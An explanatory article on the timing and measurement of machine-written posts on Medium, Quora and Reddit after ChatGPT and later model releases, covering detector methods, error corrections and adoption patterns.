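# Timing of generative AI adoption in online communities around major chatbot and model releases

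## What would adoption look like in an online community, and which releases matter?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Language models, the kind that produces text, learn from very large amounts of writing to predict which words come next. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI publicly released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model. Within weeks, people were posting its output on sites where members had previously written nearly everything themselves. Researchers have since studied archived posts to see when machine-written text arrived in each community, how much of it there was, and whether the amount jumps when a company releases a new model.

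Online communities are sites, or parts of sites, where people publish text for one another. Reddit consists of many thousands of subreddits, single-subject forums with names like r/askscience, where members submit posts, comment on them and vote them up or down. People answer strangers' questions on Quora and publish blogs and essays on Medium. On LinkedIn, a professional network, members write largely for colleagues and possible employers. People use these sites for different reasons, which affects why they might let a model write for them. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) sorted 51 of the 1,000 largest subreddits into five types: information seeking (r/askscience), social support (r/mentalhealth), discussion (r/changemyview), identity (r/teenagers) and chit-chat (r/funny). They suggest that members are tempted to use a chatbot where the point is to give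 a helpful answer, and much less so where they want to argue for their own views.

Machine-written text is text that a language model produced wholly or mostly. A post that a person wrote and a model then tidied is AI-edited, and is often hard to distinguish from machine-written text. The share is the percentage of a community's posts in a given period that are machine-written. Researchers estimate it with detectors, programs that score how likely a text is to come from a model and that are sometimes wrong. A surge is a fast rise in the share after a release, whether or not the rise lasts. Lasting adoption is a share that stays well above its pre-ChatGPT level for years.

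### Why ChatGPT differed from earlier language models

Language models could write passable prose before ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 and Codex, and ChatGPT was a conversational version of a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's November release, according to OpenAI's (2022) launch post. ChatGPT changed how people reached this ability. La Cava and colleagues describe earlier tools as software packages that required programming expertise. ChatGPT was a web page with a text box, took follow-up questions, and was free during what OpenAI called a research preview.

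OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT's launch. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees did not notice the launch, and the highest bet in a staff pool on first-week users was 100,000. The company's president reported one million users after five days. By 15 December, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company was experimenting with a daily cap on messages. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users for January 2023, and a Pew Research Center poll found that 14 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March. That poll figure does not distinguish people who tried ChatGPT once from people who draft every post with it, but a community's share of AI-written posts depends on how many members do each.

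### The releases that serve as markers

A release is the date a chatbot or model became available to the public, but companies often open a model to different groups on different days. The table lists the releases that matter most for studies of online communities and who could initially use each one. The dates for OpenAI's models come from its ChatGPT release notes, its *Model Release Notes* (2026) and a list that Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compiled for *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a study of the subreddit about the chatbot. The date for Grok comes from VentureBeat (2023). The remaining dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), a later notice by Anthropic, Pichai and Hassabis's *Introducing Gemini* (2023) and Meta (2024).

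| Date | Release | Maker | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Anyone who signed up, free |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT subscribers |
| 14 March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | Those who requested access; users of some partners' products |
| 5 November 2023 | Grok | xAI | A limited number of people in the United States |
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google | Users of Google's Bard chatbot, in English, in over 170 countries and territories |
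| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 | Anthropic | Users of Anthropic's own chatbot |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | Developers; the public through the Meta AI website |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Free and paying ChatGPT users |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Anyone, free |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Free and paying ChatGPT users, in stages |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Subscribers on eligible paid plans |
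| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | A limited set of organisations |
| 7–8 October 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT's chat window | OpenAI | Paying users on the first day, free users from the second |

March 2023 shows why the last column matters. GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out on 14 March, so a rise in the share that spring is not enough to tell which one caused it. Few ordinary forum members had access to either. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to paying subscribers and said free accounts would keep the same model. Anthropic asked would-be users to request access, although Quora, which runs one of the communities in question, already offered Claude in its chat app, Poe. If the share in a subreddit rose that month, the more likely cause is the continuing spread of the free chatbot, unless the members who post machine-written text are also the ones who pay. That is possible, since a handful of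 heavy users may account for much of that text.

Chatbots became easier to access in spring 2024. On 1 April OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without signing up. On 18 April Meta released Llama 3 together with a chat website, Meta AI, which VentureBeat described as a more direct competitor to ChatGPT. On 13 May OpenAI released GPT-4o, which free users could also use, with a lower message limit than subscribers had. Because these changes came within six weeks, a researcher working with monthly shares has almost no way to separate their effects.

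A release can also get publicity before most people can use the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", but that day the company was opening it only to selected organisations. Free users got a different model, GPT-6 Luna, five weeks later. Access to Grok was also limited at first, with a waiting list and, as Fortune (2023) reported, a plan to include it in a $16-a-month subscription to the social network X.

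Researchers differ in which releases they use as markers. Dai and colleagues use twelve OpenAI release dates but leave out GPT-4's debut in March 2023. La Cava and colleagues name GPT-4 and then, for the first half of 2024, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama without version numbers. The first Gemini and the first Grok had come out in late 2023, so the names alone do not identify the dates. The twelve dates used by Dai and colleagues are only 81 days apart on average, with no gap longer than 141 days, so any peak between the first and the last falls within about ten weeks of a release.

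### Four shapes

Suppose that a release does bring machine-written text into a community. What the share does next depends on how many members try the chatbot in each month and how many of those keep using it. Let a(s) be the percentage of members who first use it in month s, and let r(k) be the fraction of them who still use it k months later, with r(0) = 1. If all members post equally often, and those who use the chatbot let it write everything, then the share in month t is

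share(t) = a(1)·r(t−1) + a(2)·r(t−2) + … + a(t)·r(0)

Simple choices of a and r produce four shapes. The figures below are invented, and the release falls at the start of month 1.

| Shape | Who starts and who stays | Month 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step that holds | 10% of members start at once; all stay | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Spike that decays | 10% start at once; half of those left stop each month | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
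| Slow climb | 1% start each month; all stay | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Climb that levels off | 4%, 3%, 2%, then 1% start, then nobody; all stay | 4% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A step that holds means that members took up the chatbot at once and kept using it. A spike that decays means that people tried it out of curiosity, perhaps posted the result for fun, and went back to writing themselves. A slow climb means that people take it up one after another, through friends, school or work, and that any single release has at most a small effect. A climb that levels off starts the same way and stops once everyone inclined to use a chatbot already does.

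Real communities combine a temporary surge with some lasting adoption. If ten members in a hundred try the chatbot and two keep using it, the share of users rises sharply and then settles at a low level. La Cava and colleagues describe roughly this pattern on Reddit. The proportion of users posting machine-written comments peaked once the major tools were widely available, then settled slightly above its early level, which they take as a sign of a small, persistent cohort. They add that the tools are too recent for conclusions about long-term trends.

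Different behaviour can also produce the same adoption curve. In a community of a thousand, a share that sits at 10 percent for six months may come from the same hundred members throughout, or from a hundred new ones each month who try the chatbot once and never return. If twenty members start each month and a fifth of all users drop out each month, the share also climbs towards 10 percent and levels off, even though people keep coming and going. A researcher has to follow the same accounts over time to tell these cases apart. The persistent cohort on Reddit is an inference from monthly averages, which would look the same if newcomers kept replacing those who gave up. Users in that group did continue to produce a substantial part of their comments with a model well after the first peak, which weakly suggests habit.

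How much people talk about chatbots is a poor guide to how much they use them. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts, up to the end of November 2025, on r/ChatGPT, a subreddit created the day after ChatGPT launched. Posts about programming fell from 5.0 percent of the total in January 2023 to 1.6 percent in November 2025, and posts about education or studying fell from 5.1 to 1.2 percent, while the number of ChatGPT users kept growing. One explanation they offer is that people stop mentioning a tool once it is part of their working day. Some of the discussion may also have moved to more specialised subreddits.

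In the same data, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. The slow climb began with an upward bend at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. However, the method of Dai and colleagues could place a bend only on one of their twelve OpenAI dates, so May 2024 fit best among those twelve, but a day in between might fit better.

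### Flow and stock

All four shapes describe the flow, which is the machine-written share of newly published texts. The stock is the machine-written share of all texts online at a given moment, and it changes differently. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, all written by people, and gains 1,000 a month, of which 100 are machine-written. The flow is 10 percent from the first month. The stock is 100 out of 11,000, or 0.9 percent, after one month and 1,200 out of 22,000, or 5.5 percent, after a year, although members behaved the same way throughout. If they then stopped using chatbots but kept posting at the same rate, the flow would drop to zero at once, while the stock would still be 3.5 percent a year later.

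Moderators deal mainly with the flow of new AI-generated posts, and they can use its shape over time to decide whether to wait out a fad or to write standing rules and find people to enforce them. La Cava and colleagues argue that platforms need to adapt their moderation and transparency policies, particularly where trust and authenticity are central. Readers of old threads encounter the stock of AI-generated posts already there, and it helps them to know from what date a first-person answer may not come from a person. Companies that train models on community text also take in the stock, and a dated estimate of the flow would let them decide which years to filter.

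## How is the share of machine-written posts measured?

Posts carry no reliable mark of whether a person or a machine wrote them, so researchers infer the share from the wording. Classifiers trained on examples of known origin label each post as human- or machine-written. Zero-shot detectors need no such examples and calculate how closely a post follows a language model's predictions. Word-frequency methods estimate the share for a whole collection without classifying individual posts.

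### Trained classifiers

In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built OSM-Det, a classifier for social media posts. Their human examples were posts published on Medium, Quora and Reddit from 2018 to 2021, plus texts from public datasets. For machine examples, they had language models write articles from the titles and summaries of Medium posts, answer questions from Quora and Reddit, and polish existing posts. Including the public datasets, they had about 28.8 million machine samples from 12 models and 13.6 million human samples.

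OSM-Det is a version of Longformer, an existing language model that can process long texts, fine-tuned on 70 percent of the collection of labelled texts. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its answers match the known labels as often as possible. On texts held back for testing, OSM-Det was right 97.9 percent of the time, the best result among 14 detectors. The commercial detector GPTZero reached 93.3 percent, and detectors that use simple statistics of how predictable a text is reached 62 to 73 percent. The comparison favours OSM-Det because the test texts came from the same collection as its training texts, but it also scored between 92.5 and 99.9 percent on text from nine models it had not been trained on.

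The training examples also determine which posts a classifier counts as machine-written. OSM-Det's machine examples included AI-polished posts, so its measured share includes AI-edited posts as well as machine-written ones.

Pangram, a commercial classifier, gets its low false-positive rate from a training method called hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors, described in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). Hard negatives are human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written. A synthetic mirror is a machine-written text made to match a particular human text, such as a second review of the same product. The company retrains the classifier on the hard negatives and their mirrors, so that it has to find differences other than topic or format.

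Even good classifiers disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero flagged 392 of the first group and 10 of the second. The measured AI-generated share of the same thousand articles was therefore 50 percent with Pangram and 40 percent with GPTZero.

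Most classifiers label a text as either human or AI-written, which suits AI-edited posts badly. EditLens, an openly released relative of Pangram, scores how much a model has changed a text on a scale from 0 to 1. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai, Emi and colleagues had language models edit human texts using instructions such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". They measured how much each edited version differed from the original, then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone. One version treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and anything higher as AI-generated, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026).

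### Zero-shot detectors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Text from a chatbot tends to consist of tokens with high probabilities. People choose words for what they want to say, and often use less likely ones. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, turned this difference into a score:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

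Here x is the text and p(x) is the product of the probabilities that a language model gives to its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The mean μ is the average log probability the text would have if every token were replaced by a random draw from the model's predictions at that position, and σ is the standard deviation across such draws. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual tokens were more predictable than random draws from the model.

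Suppose that at one position the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average log probability of a random draw is 0.6·ln 0.6 + 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.1·ln 0.1, or −0.90. If the text uses the most likely word, which has a log probability of −0.51, that adds 0.39 to the numerator. If it uses the least likely word, at −2.30, that subtracts 1.40. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by σ.

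The program draws 10,000 alternatives for each token, scores them along with the real text, and compares the result with a threshold. Bao and colleagues found that the result is around 0 for human texts and around 3 for machine-written ones. An older program, DetectGPT, was about 340 times slower because it had to rewrite a text about a hundred times and score every version.

La Cava and colleagues chose Fast-DetectGPT for their millions of Reddit posts partly because it is fast. They also argued that existing classifiers, trained mostly on news and essays, do worse on conversation, and that they had no large set of labelled Reddit posts to train a new one.

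Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) describe in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, corrects for the effect of an unusual prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer contains improbable words because of the request. A program that looks only at predictability may then take it for human writing. Binoculars uses two closely related language models and divides one quantity by another:

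B(x) = log perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

Log perplexity is the average improbability of the text's tokens under one model. Log cross-perplexity is the average improbability, under one model, of the tokens that the other model predicts at the same positions. If the text is improbable but the models' own predictions are nearly as improbable, the topic is probably responsible, and the ratio of log perplexity to log cross-perplexity stays low. Text that scores below 0.901 counts as machine-written. The capybara text had a higher perplexity than the average for human writing, but its Binoculars score was 0.73.

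Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text with what a language model would be expected to produce in the same place. Fast-DetectGPT takes the text's log-probability, subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation, so a high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars takes the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is to a model, and divides it by the expected value, so a high score suggests a human writer. Both can mistake famous passages for machine-written text because models have processed them many times in training. The US Constitution, for example, scored 0.76 on Binoculars, which is in the machine-written range.

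Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars rarely detect AI-edited text. In a test for *SnapJudge* (2026), they caught 2.5 percent and 0.9 percent of AI-edited passages, respectively, while a version of EditLens caught 59.3 percent. A study that uses Fast-DetectGPT therefore leaves out most AI-edited posts, while one that uses OSM-Det counts many of them, so two studies of the same forum can report different shares only because they use different detectors.

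### Word frequencies

Some words became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) uses such shifts to estimate the share of AI-modified text in a whole collection. In reviews for ICLR 2024, an AI conference, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as in earlier reviews.

They start with reviews that people wrote before ChatGPT and have a language model write reviews of the same papers. For every adjective, they count the percentage of human sentences and of machine sentences that contain it. These percentages give two probabilities for any new sentence: P, its probability if a person wrote it, and Q, its probability if a model did. The collection under study is a mixture of the two:

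(1 − α)·P + α·Q

The researchers estimate α, the share of machine text, by maximum likelihood, which means they pick the value that makes the observed sentences most probable. They also test the method on mixtures of human and machine text they made themselves, where they know the true share.

The share of machine-written sentences, α, can be estimated from how often a single word appears. If an adjective occurs in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of machine sentences and 2 percent of the sentences under study, then α is (2 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 10 percent. Using many adjectives makes the estimate steadier.

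The method takes little computation and does not label individual writers as using AI, but it also cannot identify which posts or members account for the share. Its estimate includes text that a model substantially rewrote as well as text that a model wrote from scratch. The error is small but matters at low shares. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reports an estimate of 1.8 percent for a collection of consumer complaints with no machine text, 4.6 percent for one with a true share of 2.5 percent, and 26.5 percent for one with a true share of 25 percent.

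### What the threshold does

A classifier or zero-shot detector gives each post a score, and researchers choose the threshold above which they count a post as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine-written posts but wrongly flags more human ones. On short stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87 percent of ChatGPT's texts when Bao and colleagues allowed 1 percent of human texts to be wrongly flagged, and 98 percent when they allowed 10 percent.

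When few posts in a community are machine-written, the loose threshold overstates their share much more than the strict one does. Among 10,000 posts, of which 300 are machine-written, the strict threshold flags 261 of these and 97 human posts, for a measured share of 3.6 percent. The loose threshold flags 294 of the machine-written posts but also 970 human posts, for a measured share of 12.6 percent.

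La Cava and colleagues counted a post as machine-written only if its estimated probability of being so was at least 0.99, and they call the result a very conservative estimate. The size of the undercount depends on the fraction of machine-written Reddit comments the detector catches at that threshold.

Researchers can also estimate the share without a threshold. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, averaged the Fast-DetectGPT scores of all the posts in a group and tracked how the average changed. To convert the change into a share, they had four language models write posts for real Reddit titles and measured how much higher these scored than human posts. The gap was 2.48 for GPT-4o and 1.56 for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. A rise of 0.1 in the average therefore means that the share rose by 4.0 percentage points (0.1/2.48) if members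 use GPT-4o, but by 6.4 points if they use GLM-5.2, so the conversion requires a guess about which models people use.

Machine-written comments were much harder to detect than machine-written posts. For three of the four models, Fast-DetectGPT gave machine-written comments almost the same scores as human ones. Binoculars did well on comments by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but poorly on those by the other two models.

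### Short posts

Researchers usually drop short posts because they contain too little evidence to classify. In Fast-DetectGPT's formula, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the denominator grows only with the square root of that number. A machine-written text ten times as long therefore scores about three times as high. Suppose that 250-token machine-written posts average a score of 3, human posts average 0, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts would then catch 75 percent of 250-token machine-written posts, but only 8 percent of 25-token ones.

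The minimum text length varies widely. The *EditLens* demonstration page recommends at least 50 words. Ibrahim and Zaki required 200 characters, or about 40 words, and La Cava and colleagues required 250 tokens, or nearly 200 words. The 250-token minimum left 9.0 million of 38.1 million Reddit comments and 2.1 million of 4.1 million submissions (the posts that open a thread).

If a detector cannot score short text, the published share covers only long texts. Suppose 10 percent of a community's long comments are machine-written and a quarter of all comments are long. The share among all comments is 2.5 percent if nobody uses a chatbot for short replies, and 10 percent if people use one just as often for short replies. The detector cannot distinguish between these cases.

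The proportion of posts that pass a length cut-off can also change over time. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the proportion of posts with at least 200 characters of text rose from 54 to 75 percent in advice communities and from 21 to 42 percent in hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. When they reweighted the later posts to match the earlier mix of lengths, their estimate barely changed. However, reweighting cannot recover posts that were too short to score, and if chatbots lead people to write longer posts, machine-written posts will pass the cut-off more often than human ones.

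### Correcting for the detector's errors

Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate f and a sensitivity s, and that the true share in a community is t. The flagged posts consist of machine-written posts that the detector catches, a fraction t·s of all posts, and human posts that it wrongly flags, a fraction (1 − t)·f. The measured share m is their sum:

m = t·s + (1 − t)·f = f + t·(s − f)

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives the correction:

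true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent. It flags 270 of the 300 machine-written posts and 194 of the 9,700 human posts, for a total of 464, or 4.64 percent. Correcting for these error rates recovers the true share, (4.64 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 3 percent. The correction does not show which flags are wrong, and about 42 percent of the flagged posts were written by people.

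The formula works only if the error rates are known, and at small shares a slightly wrong false-positive rate makes the corrected share badly wrong. The table gives the corrected share for two measured shares, with sensitivity held at 90 percent.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share if 4.64% of posts are flagged | Corrected share if 37.2% of posts are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | 40.7% |
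| 2% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 1.9% | 39.3% |
| 4% | 0.7% | 38.6% |

If a detector flags 4.64 percent of a community's posts, the true share of machine-written posts might be 4 percent or almost zero, depending on the detector's false positive rate (the share of human-written posts it wrongly flags). Researchers seldom know that rate to within one percentage point. When the detector flags 37.2 percent of posts, the same uncertainty makes little difference, and the detector's sensitivity (the share of machine-written posts it catches) matters more. If sensitivity were 80 percent rather than 90, the true share would be 45 percent instead of 40.

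Before ChatGPT's release, the true share of machine-written posts was close to zero, so the share measured in those months directly estimates the detector's false-positive rate. This baseline has to come from the same kind of text as the posts being studied, because error rates differ between sites. OSM-Det wrongly flagged 1.36 percent of human texts from Quora and 1.82 percent from Medium. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian correction for detector errors that allows for such differences among web pages. The baseline helps with later months only if the error rates stay the same, and sensitivity in particular can change as new models appear.

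Chance adds more uncertainty in small communities. With 500 posts in a month instead of 10,000, a measured share of 4.64 percent has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. After correction, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 5 percent, even if the error rates are known exactly.

### Which writers detectors wrongly flag more often

Concern about detectors wrongly flagging non-native writers goes back to a 2023 test, cited by Hans and colleagues, in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent of essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Newer results vary widely by detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors with their standard settings on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service from 2018 to 2022. Binoculars flagged 0.0 percent of them and Fast-DetectGPT flagged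 25.2 percent, while four older detectors that use simpler statistics flagged nearly all of them.

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so these figures do not isolate the effect of writing in a second language. After native-speaking editors corrected the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of them, 31.6 percent, which suggests that polished academic prose was part of the problem. But MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged fewer after the corrections, 7.6 percent instead of 16.7 percent. Forum posts are less formal, so these rates may not apply to Reddit.

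Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars was right 99.67 percent of the time on essays from a website where non-native speakers practise their English, both before and after someone corrected the grammar. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram was not biased against non-native speakers, but *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that a version released in May 2026 has a lower false-positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. Posts that members write in their own language and translate with a chatbot are a separate difficulty. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

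In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism-related and general subreddits, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for its GPT-2 model. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts from the autism subreddits and 1.5 percent of the others. Because it flagged shorter posts more often, Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words, and the rates were 1.7 percent for the autism subreddits and 1.2 percent for the others. After adjusting for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were 25 percent higher for the autism group in the first test and 50 percent higher in the second.

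The groups are approximate, because Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic mainly from where people posted. Some of the later posts may also have been machine-written, and results from a detector built for GPT-2 are weak evidence about current detectors. Still, a difference of half a percentage point is enough to make one subreddit look like an earlier adopter than another, even if nobody in either has used a chatbot.

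Comparing each community with its own baseline removes such a difference as long as the same kinds of people keep posting. If a subreddit gains many non-native writers in the months after a release, its measured share of machine-written posts can rise even if no one changes how they write.

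## What happened on Medium, Quora and Reddit after ChatGPT came out?

Sun and colleagues built OSM-Det to track the share of AI-generated text on Medium, Quora and Reddit, and ran it on about 2.4 million texts. The texts are whole Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments. They date from January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's release, to October 2024 for Medium and Quora and July 2024 for Reddit. Sun and colleagues dropped texts that were shorter than 150 characters or less than 90 percent English, which removed 17 percent of the Medium texts, 45 percent of the Quora texts and 4 percent of the Reddit texts.

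They used the same detector for every month and site, so updates to the detector can't have caused the changes in the curves, although newer chatbots may be harder for it to catch. The measured shares include AI-edited texts.

These figures cover 2022 to 2024 and are no longer current. The detection company Originality.ai gives a much higher figure for Reddit in *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025*. 404 Media has since reported on about a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past on Medium, Reddit and three other sites.

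| | Medium | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts analysed | 1,170,821 articles | 245,131 answers | 982,440 comments |
| False-positive rate in tests | 1.82% | 1.36% | 1.70% |
| Measured share at the start of 2022 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Soon after ChatGPT's release | 10.2% (December 2022) | 15.1% (December 2022) | 2.4% (January 2023) |
| Highest month | 37.0% (October 2024) | 38.95% (August 2023) | 2.95% (between March 2023 and July 2024) |
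| End of the series | 37.0% (October 2024) | about 19.8% (autumn 2024) | 2.45% (July 2024) |

### The three curves

On Medium the share stayed near 1.8 percent until November 2022, almost exactly the detector's false-positive rate there. It rose to 10.2 percent in December and 30.2 percent by July 2023. It then stayed between 29 and 36 percent for a year and ended at 37.0 percent in October 2024. The average gain fell from nearly three points a month in the first half of 2023 to less than half a point a month after July. This is closest to the climb that levels off, although the curve was not yet flat when the data ended.

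Graphite, a marketing agency, found a similar curve for articles across the web. Using the average of three detectors, it estimated that the AI-generated share reached 36 percent within twelve months of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after twenty-four. Medium's share was about the same as the wider web's after one year and lower after two. Since Graphite did not use OSM-Det, that detector probably does not explain the shape of Medium's curve.

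Quora's share rose faster and then fell. It jumped to 15.1 percent in December 2022, peaked at 38.95 percent in August 2023, moved between 22 and 31 percent for much of 2024 and fell to about 19.8 percent that autumn. Of the four shapes, the decaying spike fits best, but not well, because Quora took nine months to peak and kept about half of its gain. The sample averages 7,200 answers a month, so the margin of error is about one percentage point and chance cannot explain the 19-point fall.

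Sun and colleagues also report a slight increase on Quora, to 2.87 percent in November 2022, and describe it as following ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT came out on November 30, so members wrote nearly all of that month's answers before they could have used it. Ordinary variation in the sample or in the detector's errors is a more likely cause.

The length cut-off also makes Quora's share of machine-written answers uncertain. Chatbots tend to give long answers, so the 45 percent of texts that Sun and colleagues dropped may have contained few machine-written ones. If they contained none, and the cut removed the same proportion every month, the peak share among all Quora answers would have been about 21 percent rather than 39.

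Reddit's share appears to have risen slightly and stayed higher. It was around 1.3 percent through November 2022, rose to 2.4 percent in January 2023 and 2.9 percent in February, and then stayed between 1.9 and 3.0 percent until July 2024.

Word counts give some support to these differences. Sun and colleagues picked out adjectives, adverbs and connecting words that are frequent in machine text, such as "crucial", "various" and "additionally", and others that are frequent in human text, such as "pretty", "probably" and "actually". As chatbots spread, the machine words became more common on Medium and Quora, and the human words became less common. On Reddit, the human words stayed frequent and the machine words stayed rare. This evidence is not fully independent of the detector, because the word lists come from the same collection of texts used to train it.

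### What remains after correction

The correction formula needs a false-positive rate and a sensitivity for each site. Sun and colleagues do not publish a separate sensitivity, but they report that OSM-Det was right on 99.5 percent of test texts from Medium and 98.4 percent from Reddit. Taking those figures as the sensitivity, the last measured shares become:

Medium: (37.03 − 1.82) / (99.5 − 1.82) = 36.0 percent

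Reddit: (2.45 − 1.70) / (98.4 − 1.70) = 0.8 percent

Medium's figure falls by one percentage point, and Reddit's falls by two thirds. Under these assumptions, people wrote about seven in ten of the Reddit comments that OSM-Det flagged as AI-generated in July 2024.

The false-positive rate for Reddit is uncertain. OSM-Det flagged 1.70 percent of the human test comments but only 1.3 percent of Reddit comments from 2022, when almost no one could have posted chatbot output. Correcting the 2022 figure with the test rate would give a negative share. The 2022 comments are a better guide because they come from the same collection as the later ones. Using 1.3 percent as the false-positive rate gives a corrected share of 1.2 percent for July 2024. But the 0.4-point gap between the two sets of human comments is a third of the rise since 2022, so a modest change in what people discuss, or in who comments,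 could account for a good part of that rise.

The sensitivity is probably too high, particularly for Reddit. For the training and test texts, Sun and colleagues prompted models to answer Reddit questions with an introduction, a body and a conclusion. Few people write comments like that, and someone who wants to pass unnoticed can ask a chatbot for two casual sentences instead. The detector's accuracy also depends on its training examples. When they left the social media texts out of the training, accuracy was still 97.5 percent on Medium but only 68.4 percent on Quora and 63.1 percent on Reddit, not far above guessing.

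The table compares the sensitivity from the tests with an invented figure of 70 percent.

| Last month | Assumed false-positive rate | Measured share | Corrected, sensitivity from the tests | Corrected, sensitivity of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, October 2024 | 1.82% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 51.6% |
| Reddit, July 2024 | 1.70% (human test comments) | 2.45% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Reddit, July 2024 | 1.30% (comments from 2022) | 2.45% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

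If the detector misses many machine-written texts, Medium's true share could be far above the published one. Reddit's stays under 2 percent in every row. For Reddit's share to reach 10 percent, the detector would have to catch only about 13 percent of machine-written texts, which is conceivable for short, casual replies but not for the kind of text on which Sun and colleagues tested it.

They attribute Reddit's low share to its culture, in which members of a subreddit share jargon and memes that models reproduce badly and downvote comments that sound too fluent. They tested neither idea. An average over all of Reddit can also hide a few subreddits where the share is high. The next section covers a much larger study of 51 subreddits, which can address that problem.

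### Quora's fall and the Poe explanation

Sun and colleagues suggest that the 2023 launch of Poe, Quora's app for talking to chatbots, led to a rise in AI-generated answers, and that these answers then declined because many users found Poe too weak for their daily needs.

The timing of Poe's release does not fit the start of Quora's rise. Gruber (2022) quotes Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, announcing on 21 December 2022 that Poe was starting an invitation-only beta test on Apple's iOS. TechRadar's *Quora wants to help you talk like ChatGPT* added that the app was not connected to Quora. Quora's share was already 15.1 percent that month. Medium's share also jumped in December, though Medium had no such app, so ChatGPT, which was free and public, explains the December rise better than Poe does.

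Poe may have contributed later, since it opened to the public in February 2023 and the share kept rising until August. But a TechCrunch report carried by LBC Group describes people publishing a chatbot's replies on their Poe profiles and in Poe's feed, which would not by itself put those replies on Quora.

The evidence for the second half of the explanation is even thinner. Sun and colleagues give no monthly figures for Poe's use, no information on which chatbot wrote the flagged answers and no survey of users who gave up on Poe. When the investment firm a16z explained its investment in Quora, it ranked Poe among the five largest generative AI properties and said users had built more than a million bots on it. As an investor, a16z may have been overly enthusiastic, and Poe could have been large while still losing the people who write on Quora. But disappointment with Poe is an odd reason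 to stop posting machine-written answers when ChatGPT was free.

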